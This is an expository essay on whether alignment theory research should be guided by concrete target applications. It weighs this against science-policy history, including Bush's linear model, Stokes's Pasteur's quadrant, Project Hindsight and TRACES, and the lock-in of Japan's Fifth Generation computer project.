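# Should alignment theory be steered by concrete target applications?

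## The question and the ideas it rests on

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much other alignment research consists of experiments on trained models. A theorist instead describes a system on paper, defines good behaviour for it, and tries to prove that some method of training or supervision produces that behaviour, or that no method can.

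Alignment theorists and their funders have to choose which problems to work on. They can start from a description of some future system and work on the problems that must be solved before it is safe to run. Or they can work on the questions that look deepest, expecting the answers to matter whatever future systems turn out to be. The choice now affects how a lot of money is spent. In 2026 Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the philanthropic funder had committed $108 million, with another $52 million depending on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, debated much the same choice in 2025.

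Two problems show the difference. The first is whether a trusted checker with limited computing power can learn to solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful system that it cannot trust. It comes from *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of problems for people who study how much computation a task requires, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds alignment research. The problem starts from a practical need. As AI systems improve, people will have to judge outputs that they cannot check unaided, and they will want help from AI systems they trust. A method that works only when the checker is as powerful as the system would not meet that need, even if its proof were elegant.

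By contrast, agent foundations is the search for a general mathematical account of agents and how they reason. Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, describes the area as work on "building blocks that might be useful" for plans to align superintelligence, such as agency, abstraction and decision theory. A typical question would be what distinguishes an agent, a physical system that pursues goals, from a system that merely behaves regularly. People who run particular systems don't currently need the answer.

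The checker problem has a target application, meaning a specific future use, described in advance, that determines which theoretical problems people work on and what counts as solving them. A deployment vision is a fuller target application that also states who would run the system, in what setting and with what safeguards.

Funders seldom support only targeted work or only open-ended work. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* names two goals, both of which are applications in a broad sense: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that do not try. Yet the institute also invites projects outside its lists, and its complexity agenda ends with an entry for "moonshots" that has no subproblems. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the same fund, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justified the grant by the value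 of "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" when nobody knows which approaches will last. The practical dispute is therefore about how much research to tie to target applications, and how early a target should start to rule out other work.

### Bush's line from basic to applied research

The argument is much older than AI. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, how the government could support science in peacetime. Bush replied in July 1945 with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which the US National Science Foundation has reissued (NSF, 2023). Bush wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends". It yields general knowledge of nature, which helps with many practical problems but may not completely answer any of them. Applied research is meant to provide the complete answers.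 Bush concluded that basic research is the "pacemaker of technological progress", because new products rest on new principles and industry would eventually stagnate if everyone neglected the search for them.

Bush argued for leaving researchers alone on the grounds that nobody can predict the result of a particular investigation. He called it a statistical certainty that some fraction of all investigations would prove useful, though he gave no statistics to support this. He also noted that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different purposes. On this argument, a funder who cannot tell in advance which investigations will prove useful should fund a wide range of them.

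The examples also fit the principle imperfectly. Many leaders of radar development had spent the years before the war exploring the atomic nucleus. This is good evidence that people trained in pure physics can turn to urgent practical work, but not that findings about the nucleus led to radar. Penicillin is partly a counterexample, because government coordination took it from the laboratory to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. Bush answered that coordination suits the development of a drug that has already been discovered, but that researchers need freedom to discover one.

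Fifty years later, the political scientist Donald Stokes reduced Bush's picture to two canons in *Completing the Bush Model*. The first is that basic research must stay clear of thoughts about use, because applied work drives out pure work wherever the two mix. The second is that basic research, if protected in this way, turns into technology by a fixed route, from basic to applied research, then to development, then to production. This route is the "linear model" of later science policy.

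Stokes also explained its success. After the war, scientists wanted to keep government funding without government control. Bush's plan for a single self-governing foundation would have given them both, but it failed. By the time the NSF opened in 1950, nuclear, military and medical research had gone to other agencies, leaving the foundation with mostly pure research in universities. It therefore had good reason to endorse the view that pure research is the ultimate source of technology. This makes the view's popularity poor evidence for it, though the view may still be true.

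### Stokes's two axes

Louis Pasteur belongs at both ends of Bush's line from basic to applied research. He wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level so that he could deal with sick silkworms, anthrax in sheep, spoiled wine and rabies. To accommodate such cases, Stokes replaced the single scale with two axes, one for how much a quest for understanding drives the research and one for how much considerations of use drive it. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, published in 1997 after Stokes's death, sets out the scheme in full.

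| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | No name; for example, careful records of bird markings | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind while working out the structure of the atom, whereas Thomas Edison and his staff focused almost entirely on use. Edison once heated a filament in a vacuum and saw what is now called the Edison effect, but he just recorded it in a notebook and went on with the light bulb. Stokes suggested that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of the electron if he had been more curious about what the effect meant. Pasteur's cell holds what Stokes called use-inspired basic research, which people choose for its use as well as for the fundamental understanding it seeks. Both axes are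 matters of degree, so the table's four boxes make the categories look sharper than Stokes thought they were.

Stokes also argued that basic science can follow from technology. Irving Langmuir, for example, grew fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured, which nobody had seen before the technology existed. Working out their physics won him a Nobel Prize and gave the company the basis for valuable patents. Alignment theorists often lack Langmuir's advantage of having the technology available to study, because many of the systems they reason about do not exist yet.

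Some AI safety researchers have taken up Stokes's category by name. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* proposes that the use inspiring basic work should be the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

The most serious objection to Stokes is that his scheme, which sorts research by what the researcher wanted while doing it, takes far too short a view. *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that would retire the words "basic" and "applied", supports this objection with a chain of Nobel Prizes in Physics. Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer invented layered semiconductor structures, which made faster switching possible and allowed lasers to run at practical temperatures. Horst Stormer and Daniel Tsui built on that work to study electrons in two dimensions, and found what looked like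 particles with a third of an electron's charge. That discovery led to high-frequency transistors for mobile phones. Sorting each piece of work by what its researchers had in mind at the time would leave out most of this history.

The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant* makes a similar point at a smaller scale. It argues that Pasteur and the inventors of the transistor pursued either understanding or use at any given time, and switched quickly between the two. The transistor team wanted a device, but had to stop several times to learn more about matter before going back to engineering. Pasteur was studying livestock diseases when a botched experiment gave him the clue to a vaccine.

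A good part of the defence comes from the psychologist David Klahr. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) points out that, fifteen pages after the famous table, the book has a neglected diagram of paths over time. Pure research may lead to use-inspired work, or applied work may lead back to theory, sometimes without passing through Pasteur's cell at all. So Stokes did not think of a project as fixed in one cell. Klahr also insists that Stokes ranked no cell above another, and lists papers that added arrows to the table, all converging on Pasteur's cell. Klahr perhaps goes a little far here. Even if Stokes did not rank the cells, he advocated for Pasteur's when he ended the anniversary talk by asking for a new understanding of science that would "accent the importance" of work in it.

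There is also a practical defence. A funder has to decide before the work begins, when there is little to go on besides the researcher's purpose and plan. A history of where the results ended up fifty years later is more accurate, but it comes too late to inform that decision. The objection does show that a label given when the grant is made may be wrong five years later, so anyone who wants to know how a target affected a piece of research has to follow both over time.

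### Lock-in, falsifiability, grounding and exploration

Critics of targets worry about premature lock-in, which means committing to a design, formalism or use before anyone has compared the alternatives, and then finding the choice hard to reverse. A group that proves all its theorems about one training method, and teaches its students only the mathematics of that method, will struggle to switch to another if developers stop using it.

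Those who favour targets reply that a target gives a theory something to be checked against. Part of what they mean is falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, a theorist might assume that the pieces of evidence an AI system offers for a conclusion are independent of one another. That assumption is falsifiable because someone could measure whether the pieces tend to be wrong together. Grounding is the practice of regularly checking research against something outside the theory, such as an experiment, a user or a working system. A theorist who has people try out each new version of a supervision method is grounding the work.

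Mathematics complicates the matter, because a mathematical claim can be refuted without any observation. UK AISI has a proof about AI debate, a method in which AI systems argue a question before a judge, that relies on an impractically slow algorithm. The institute suspects that no faster algorithm would work, and invites readers to prove this or find a counterexample. Either result would settle that claim, but not whether debate works with real judges and AI systems. The institute acknowledges that its theorems assume everyone knows which steps in an argument are shaky, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

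Exploration is research that follows open questions without a use fixed in advance, as physicists did when they studied the nucleus before anyone needed them for radar. Choosing a target focuses research but leaves less room for exploration, and this tradeoff may be changing. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told Tom Reed of the podcast 80,000 Hours that theory may be unusually easy to automate, since AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. If so, exploring many directions will take less effort, and the hard part will be choosing among the results. Resolution's founders argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that theory helps with this choice because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Requiring proofs is an excellent way to filter out false claims but a weaker way to filter out irrelevant ones, so many true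 theorems about systems that nobody will build could remain.

### Use, test and deadline

Arguments about targets often conflate having a use in mind, having a test, and having a deadline, though a project can have one without the others. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, separates them in the *Heilmeier Catechism*, a set of eight questions it asks about every proposed programme. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, asked who cares and what difference success would make. He had separate questions for how long the work would take and what the mid-term and final "exams" would be.

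A use, a test and a deadline can each exist without the others. For more than 350 years, Fermat's Last Theorem had a clear test, since a proof or a counterexample would settle it, but no use and no deadline. Research on how to align a superintelligent system has an obvious use but no direct test, because no such system exists. Irving's account of what theory is for includes both a use and a test. A result might show that one family of algorithms works and that another fails against a particular obstacle, and companies would then know what to scale up and what to abandon. On this view a proof of failure is also useful, which is not true of every research programme with a use in mind.

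The speed of research is a separate matter from its intended use. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which according to Hemmadi (2026) will develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will bypass academic peer review to publish as fast as it can. Skipping peer review removes one check on the work, but the methods would have the same use if the institute worked more slowly.

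Bush wrote that industry is "inhibited by preconceived goals", by its own clearly defined standards and by constant commercial pressure. These are roughly a use, a test and a deadline, and Bush blamed all three together for the weakness of basic science in company laboratories. The careers of Edison and Pasteur suggest that the three do not deserve equal blame. Both men had a use firmly in view. Edison, according to Stokes, passed over the electron in a "headlong rush toward commercial illumination", while Pasteur, who also had practical men to satisfy, stopped to find out why things spoiled. Two careers are too few to generalize from, but they show that it is possible to pursue a use without rushing. *The False Dichotomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for this combination as national policy, with social need driving the research and researchers keeping the flexibility of traditional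 basic science.

The distinction matters for lock-in. A broad application, such as supervising systems stronger than the supervisor, leaves many formalisms open. A fixed end date leaves fewer, because a team that finds out late that it chose badly has no time to start again. An early test can expose a bad choice while it is still easy to change, but it can also tie the work to whatever the test happens to measure.

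To compare research programmes, then, one has to ask who set each programme's target, what would have counted as failure, how hard the target was to change, and what survived the change. The target for Pasteur's work on fermentation came from French makers of wine, beer and vinegar, who wanted better processes. If their product had gone on spoiling, anyone could have tasted the failure. Moving from their problem to the biology of microbes was probably easy, since it mostly required one scientist to shift his attention. The discovery of anaerobic metabolism, the ability of some organisms to live without oxygen, survived the change. A programme with hundreds of staff, a set of suppliers and a published plan cannot change its target so easily.

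## Project Hindsight and TRACES: counting where useful inventions came from

In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to settle the argument about undirected research. Each had investigators trace the ideas behind a set of finished technologies and count how many came from people with a use in mind. The Defense Department's investigators concluded that almost none of the recent advances in its weapons came from undirected science, while the National Science Foundation's investigators concluded that about 70 percent of the events behind five civilian inventions came from it.

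### How Hindsight traced its weapons

The Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and administrators wanted to know what the money had bought. Colonel Raymond Isenson directed the inquiry and wrote its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), for the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The investigators chose 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, two naval mines, a howitzer, a night-vision scope and a navigation satellite. Where they could, they picked items with an older counterpart that did roughly the same job.

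A team of scientists and engineers then analyzed each weapon for science or technology that the older weapon lacked. They asked the developers where each new idea had come from, then traced it from source to source until they reached the originator. They called each step a "research or exploratory development event", meaning the conception of an idea and the work that first showed it to be feasible. An event had to be short enough for the team to say who did the work, who paid and why.

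If the older weapon already used a cruder version of a technology, the team traced the technology back only to when engineers developed that weapon, generally after 1945. Otherwise it went back to about 1945, or to about 1935 for science.

The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Science meant mathematics, theory and experiments on natural phenomena. Technology included developing a new material or showing that a device could perform a function. Isenson also split research by motive. Directed research starts from a stated problem and ends with a report to whoever posed it, while undirected research starts from an observation and ends with a report to other scientists. In 1967 Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, the official who had conceived the project, put undirected science at 0.3 percent of all events, or about two of the 710, which leaves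 a little under 9 percent for directed science.

One event shows how hard motives can be to classify. As a model of how to fill in the form, the final report uses the discovery that a satellite's whole orbit can be calculated from the changing pitch of its radio signal during a single pass. Physicists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked this out over about six months, and it became the basis of the navigation satellite. They had started by listening to Sputnik, the first satellite, out of curiosity. By the steps in Isenson's definition, this looks undirected because it began with an observation. But the physicists worked in a Navy-funded laboratory, among people who knew a great deal about guiding missiles.

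Scientists attacked Project Hindsight as soon as the first results came out. AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal programme officers thought the study had no direct bearing on whether basic research in general is useful. But they liked the method and were considering using it to find out which federal research produced new concepts for basic science.

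### The National Science Foundation's reply

The foundation, which mostly funded pure research, paid a research institute in Illinois to do its own study of where inventions came from. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers magnetic ferrites (ceramic compounds used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them.

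The investigators sorted events into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. Nonmission research sought knowledge without special regard for its application. Mission-oriented research gathered information for a specific application before anyone built a prototype. The events they traced went back as far as the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and includes work in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Events were most frequent in the 1930s, and the history ends with the first commercial use of ferrites in computers in the early 1950s.

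About 70 percent of the events were nonmission research, 20 percent were mission-oriented and 10 percent were development. Nonmission research was most frequent between twenty and thirty years before the invention appeared.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment | 5 new civilian inventions |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for science | 1850s |
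| What counted | Only what the older weapon lacked | The whole background of the invention |
| Where the count stopped | At use in the weapon, including work done during its development | At the invention's first introduction |
| Share of undirected research | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

### Why the two counts disagree

The usual explanation is the time window, and the TRACES figures allow an estimate of its effect. Of 100 typical TRACES events, 70 are nonmission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 development. About 70 percent of the nonmission events and 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones happened more than twenty years before the invention. A twenty-year window would exclude these, leaving 21 nonmission events and about 12 mission-oriented ones. If all 10 development events fell inside the window, the nonmission share would drop from 70 percent to just under half. The window therefore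 matters a lot, but on its own it falls far short of explaining the gap between 70 percent and 0.3 percent.

The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Hindsight's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor and counted only the differences, so they left out any physics that both generations relied on, however essential it was. Isenson wrote that none of the scientific events would have been possible without one or more of the great theories, such as thermodynamics or quantum mechanics. Fewer than 16 percent of the technology events drew on science from after 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. TRACES began with inventions that had no close predecessor, so its investigators had to include the kind of foundational science that Hindsight's teams had left out.

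The two studies also defined events differently. Hindsight counted a new material as "technology" whatever its maker wanted, so it would have included a magnetic compound made in order to understand magnetism. TRACES could have counted the same work as nonmission research, because each invention's team judged motives for itself. The studies also stopped counting at different points. In Hindsight, 60 percent of the events for the Minuteman II missile happened after its development had started, when engineers were solving problems created by the design. TRACES stopped at the first introduction of each invention and so missed all later improvements.

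Both studies also counted all events as equally important. Isenson defended this by asking what use a transistor would be in a missile's computer if the capacitors around it were still large, leaky and impregnated with wax. He was right that a weapon needs all its parts, but that doesn't mean they were equally hard to develop. Any of several companies might have developed a better capacitor within a few years, whereas the transistor depended on decades of work on electrons in solids.

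Hindsight's method was fairly reliable. Two of its teams studied the same torpedo separately, and although one examined almost 40 percent more events, their breakdowns by funder, type of organisation and cost were essentially the same. But the project traced only the recent improvements in existing weapons, and it is hardly surprising that most of those came from people who were trying to improve weapons.

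Isenson identified four bodies of science on which many of the weapons studied by Hindsight depended: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion, and transistors and their associated components. In each case, most of the research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were "acutely aware of the detailed problems confronting design engineers". In the previous section's terms, the people guiding the research had a broad application in view but no deployment vision for a single product.

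Isenson also looked at a sample of important contributions from outside the group of recognised experts. Each time, the successful researcher had disagreed with colleagues about which approach was worth pursuing, left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent funders, even though people remember the study as the case against academic freedom. This conclusion is relevant to lock-in because a single funder with a single target would have stopped that work.

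### Medicine, and the problem of counting backwards

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known count in medicine, *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, in 1976. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease since the 1940s, then identified 529 key papers that made those advances possible. In 41 percent of the papers, the researchers' goal had nothing to do with the later treatment.

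The same study also found that 62 percent of the papers were basic research, and this figure became more famous. Comroe and Dripps counted work as basic if it sought the mechanism behind an effect, even when a doctor did it to help patients. Much of the 62 percent is therefore what Stokes later called use-inspired. The 41 percent figure is the better estimate of undirected work, and it lies between the Hindsight and TRACES results.

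Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason (2003) revisited the study in *From Bedside to Bench* and judged that nobody could reliably repeat it. In their own count for advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, the share of basic research ranged from 2 to 21 percent, depending on the method. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a paper on how to weigh the benefits of animal experiments, still cites the older result as evidence that basic research can benefit patients. That claim is sound, since a single example would establish it, but backward counts cannot show how often basic research benefits patients.

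The reason is a selection effect. Suppose that funders support 1,000 undirected projects, of which 1 percent lead to something useful, and 100 directed projects, of which 10 percent do. Each group produces ten successes. An investigator who starts from the successes and works backwards will report that half came from undirected research, and may conclude that the two approaches do equally well, even though a directed project was ten times as likely to succeed. In general, if there are N₁ undirected projects with success rate p₁, and N₂ directed projects with success rate p₂, the backward count measures

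N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂).

A funder wants to know p₁ and p₂, but can't calculate them from this fraction without knowing how many projects of each kind there were.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering took account of total research spending in only one comparison, which was between funders. Industry and other federal agencies had paid for nearly 40 percent of American research in the relevant areas, yet only about 5 percent of the events came from work that the Defense Department had not supported directly or indirectly. Isenson did not make a similar comparison between the success rates of directed and undirected research. He acknowledged that his teams had studied only successes and had no control group, and explained that failures are hard to define. For example, the Navaho missile never entered service, but other projects used much of its technology.

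The same effect distorts the examples people choose in this debate. Defenders of undirected research cite the transistor and defenders of targets cite the Apollo programme, but both sides rarely mention their failures, such as the physics papers from the transistor's decade that nobody ever used, or the targeted programmes that produced nothing useful.

Counting forwards avoids the problem, because the failures stay in the sample. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 101 papers, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly described a major potential use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one positive trial. Five were licensed for clinical use, and only one of these became widely used. All these scientists had a use in mind, so the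 study measures how often use-inspired work falls short, even in a field with plenty of money and a clear test. It doesn't show that undirected work does better, because it had no comparison group of papers that described no such use.

The same article also covers stroke research, which had a very specific target. Researchers had tested 1,026 candidate treatments in animals. The ones they took forward to human patients had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the ones they left behind, so the animal results don't seem to have guided their choices.

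### Comparing grants and comparing scientists

Later economists had databases large enough to include the failures. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat followed more than 365,000 grants made by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2007. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30 percent produced a paper that someone else's patent later cited. Grants for basic research were about as likely as grants for applied research to be linked to a patent.

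This is much better evidence than a backward count, because it includes every grant, whether or not it led to a patent. But a patent can cite a paper that contributed little to the invention, and most patents are worth little. More importantly, the NIH exists to improve health, so even its most basic grants go to work that somebody thought relevant to medicine. The finding suggests that within an agency with a broad mission, giving each project its own application makes little difference to later patents, but this might not hold for an agency with no mission.

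Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat (2025) used similar data in *What If NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* They used reviewers' scores to identify the grants that would have gone unfunded if the budget had been 40 percent smaller. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved in the US since 2000 had a patent that cited research from those grants. The drugs might have existed without the grants, but the finding suggests that lower-ranked grants contribute a good deal and that a funder should be wary of cutting everything that looks less promising.

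*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared people instead of projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds biologists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and reviews them leniently the first time. A standard NIH grant at the time ran for three to five years, funded a project described in advance, and was hard to renew without results. The economists compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won similar early prizes, weighted so that the two groups had similar records beforehand.

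After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published about 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and about twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before, and moved into new topics more often. We would expect more hits and more flops if the investigators were taking bigger risks, but it would be hard to explain both if the institute had simply picked better scientists.

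Hughes money was also more generous and more prestigious, and the institute's selectors may have seen promise that didn't show in the past records used for matching. But both groups worked in biomedicine with the same broad uses in view. They differed most in how soon they faced a test, how much of the plan was fixed in advance, and what happened if they failed. The study is therefore evidence against early deadlines and rigid plans, but provides little evidence about whether to have a target application.

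### Alignment theory as a case

Nobody could do a useful Hindsight study of alignment theory yet. There are too few finished safeguards to trace, and the ones in use protect today's models, so tracing them would favour whatever work produced results fastest, just as Hindsight's cutoff did. Patents and citations would not help much either, because even a useful proof that a supervision method cannot work leaves no product to trace.

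The time lags do apply to alignment theory to some extent, and they are a problem for both sides. In Hindsight, a result from directed science typically took nine years to reach the design of a weapon, while some undirected results took twenty or more. Even nine years is too slow if AI systems far more capable than people arrive within a few years. Hardware and military procurement account for part of those lags, and a theorem can spread in a week, so the figures are at best a loose guide. But directed results plausibly get used sooner in theoretical work too, because someone who already has a problem will notice its solution sooner than someone who has to discover that an old theorem applies.

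The advances studied in TRACES and by Comroe and Dripps drew on decades of undirected research by others. Alignment theory is young and has less such work of its own, but it can borrow from complexity theory, game theory and statistics. A concrete target is less risky if most of what it needs already exists in those fields. If it needs a basic concept that no field has worked out, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, the history of weapons that reused nineteenth-century physics is a poor precedent.

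Funders could collect better evidence from now on at little cost. When making each grant, they would need to record whether it had a target application and how specific that application was. They would then need to follow up every grant, including the ones that produced nothing useful.

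## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project: a formalism chosen ten years ahead

A funder who follows up every grant can still suffer from lock-in. Economists have mostly studied lock-in in markets, where a few early buyers can lead everyone after them to adopt the same technology. In Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, it came from the planners, who by the end of 1981 had settled on a style of programming for the computers of the 1990s. Engineers then spent eleven years building machines for it, while the rest of the industry took a different approach.

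### Arthur's model of lock-in

Many technologies improve as more people use them, because engineers learn from experience and users gain from compatibility, as a railway does when its neighbours use the same track gauge. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur analysed how this affects a market in which two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one.

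Users arrive one at a time. Each picks whichever technology is worth more at that moment and keeps it. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. The value of a technology to a user is a starting value plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. Write n_A and n_B for the numbers who have already chosen A and B, and suppose the values are these:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
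|---|---|---|
| Users who lean towards A | 10 + n_A | 7.5 + n_B |
| Users who lean towards B | 7.5 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

If the first three users all happen to lean towards A, they choose it. To a user who leans towards B, A is now worth 10.5 and B only 10, so that user picks A as well. This puts A further ahead, and nobody ever chooses B. If the first three users all lean towards B instead, everyone chooses B. There is a one in four chance that the first three users all lean the same way and so decide the outcome, and on average it takes nine users for one technology to get three ahead. Arthur described the lead as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which goes up or down by one with each user until it reaches a barrier and can't come back.

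In general, users who lean towards A start at a_R for A and b_R for B, and gain r for each earlier adopter. They switch to B once

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r.

A strong initial preference therefore delays lock-in, and fast improvement brings it closer.

The winner may be the worse technology. Suppose each adopter added 2 to B's value instead of 1. Three early users who lean towards A would still settle the market on A. After 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 110 to the next user who leans that way. B would be worth 207.5 to that user if the same 100 people had chosen it, so the result is poor even though everyone chose sensibly. A subsidy of 50 for B would change nothing at this point, because even a user who leans towards B gets 107.5 from A and only 10 from B.

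Arthur left out some things that matter in real markets, such as technology owners who cut prices to win early customers. Not every technology improves with use, either. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers run out of good places for dams, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also share a market if their improvements level off. When standards compete, expectations can make lock-in more likely, because people have a reason to choose the standard they think will win. Arthur raised this point in both the 1983 paper and the published version, Arthur (1989).

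The economist Robin Cowan applied this reasoning to nuclear power in a 1990 study. Most civil reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Yet in the first years of civil nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked more likely to dominate, and Nuclear Engineering International cites Cowan's study for the view that the reasons for choosing light water lay largely outside the technology. An important reason was that the US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and backed light water, so American manufacturers already had experience with that type when utilities began to order power stations. Each new station added to this experience. The submarine therefore helped to decide the design of power stations, even though they don't have to fit inside a hull.

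### A plan for knowledge-processing machines

In the mid-1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) asked a computing industry body to investigate a computer that would break with existing designs. Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, contains extracts from a history of the project by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of its research centre. A committee and its subcommittee met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. They considered machines for drawing inferences, machines for very large databases, powerful workstations, distributed computers and supercomputers for science. The planners therefore compared alternatives, at least for the kind of computer to build. But they also wanted original Japanese technology that would fit government policy, and these aims favoured breaking with existing designs.

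The computer scientist Carl Hewitt puts more weight on industrial rivalry. According to his *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), MITI wanted to answer the charge that Japan merely copied American computers. Logic programming had developed mainly outside the United States, so it offered a way to overtake American companies. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an unsigned history, adds a domestic motive. In 1984 a senior MITI official projected a large shortage of programmers by 1990, and the ministry hoped that new machines would reduce the need for conventional programming.

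The planners called their vision "knowledge information processing". Their machines would store facts and rules about a subject and draw conclusions from them, to help with tasks such as understanding language or reasoning about the law. A logic programming language would connect the knowledge applications at the top of the design to a large number of processors at the bottom. The committee also set a target of building a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one use of a rule.

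MITI founded a research centre called ICOT to run the project and spent about 54 billion yen on the project over eleven years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put this at $417 million and counted around 100 young engineers. The first stage, on basic technologies, cost about 8 billion yen, and the second, on small and medium subsystems, about 22 billion. The rest, a little under half, paid for the final stage and its full prototype.

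According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, planners wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the stage before, and the budget was to depend on results. The programming language was much harder to change, because engineers were building hardware for it while programmers were building applications on it. Kazunori Ueda, who designed the core of the language that ICOT eventually used, describes logic programming as the project's "central working hypothesis" in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018). ICOT could not easily have given up that hypothesis if it had turned out to be wrong.

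### What logic programming does, and what ICOT gave up

A logic programmer writes down facts and rules and leaves the computer to find the steps that lead to an answer. The best-known logic language is Prolog, which dates from 1972. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, use a two-rule program for joining lists as a test of whether a language counts as Prolog. In words, the rules are:

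- Joining the empty list to any list X gives X.
- If joining T to Y gives Z, then joining "H followed by T" to Y gives "H followed by Z".

If someone asks Prolog to join [1, 2] to [c, d], it uses the second rule twice and the first rule once, and returns [1, 2, c, d]. The same two rules also work backwards, so the programmer doesn't have to write a procedure for splitting lists. If someone asks which pairs of lists join to make [1, 2], Prolog finds all three: the empty list and [1, 2]; [1] and [2]; and [1, 2] and the empty list.

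Prolog finds these answers by search. Suppose a program needs a split in which the first part has exactly one item. Prolog tries the first rule and gets an empty first part, which has the wrong length. It then returns to the last point where it had a choice, tries the second rule, and reaches [1] and [2]. Programmers call this backtracking, and Prolog does it automatically.

Backtracking is hard to combine with hundreds of processors working at once. If one processor has acted on the empty first part, for example by sending a message to another, then backtracking means undoing the other processor's work too. Furukawa considered the lack of concurrency a serious problem inherent in Prolog, and ICOT's researchers looked for a concurrent logic language. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain and Ehud Shapiro in Israel had designed languages based on "committed choice", in which each rule begins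 with a short test called a guard. The computer picks a rule whose guard succeeds and permanently discards the others. If it commits to the empty first part and the length turns out to be wrong, the program fails unless the programmer has written extra code to produce and check the other splits.

In 1985 Ueda designed a simpler language of this kind, Guarded Horn Clauses, and ICOT made it the core of its own language, KL1. Engineers could then build parallel hardware for KL1 while programmers wrote software in it. Furukawa thought Ueda's invention was the most important achievement for the project's success.

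Yet automatic search was a large part of logic programming's appeal for knowledge applications. ICOT's Takashi Chikayama acknowledged in *Parallel Basic Software* (1994) that giving it up had made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog. His colleagues had to extend a separate theorem prover to provide what applications needed and KL1 lacked. Körner and colleagues argue that the project lost an essential part of Prolog's elegance and functionality, and probably some of its own impact as a result. Hewitt goes further, arguing that ICOT's programmers had trouble with concurrency even after the change, because Prolog-style rules are awkward for standard problems such as letting many programs read a shared file while only one at a time may write to it.

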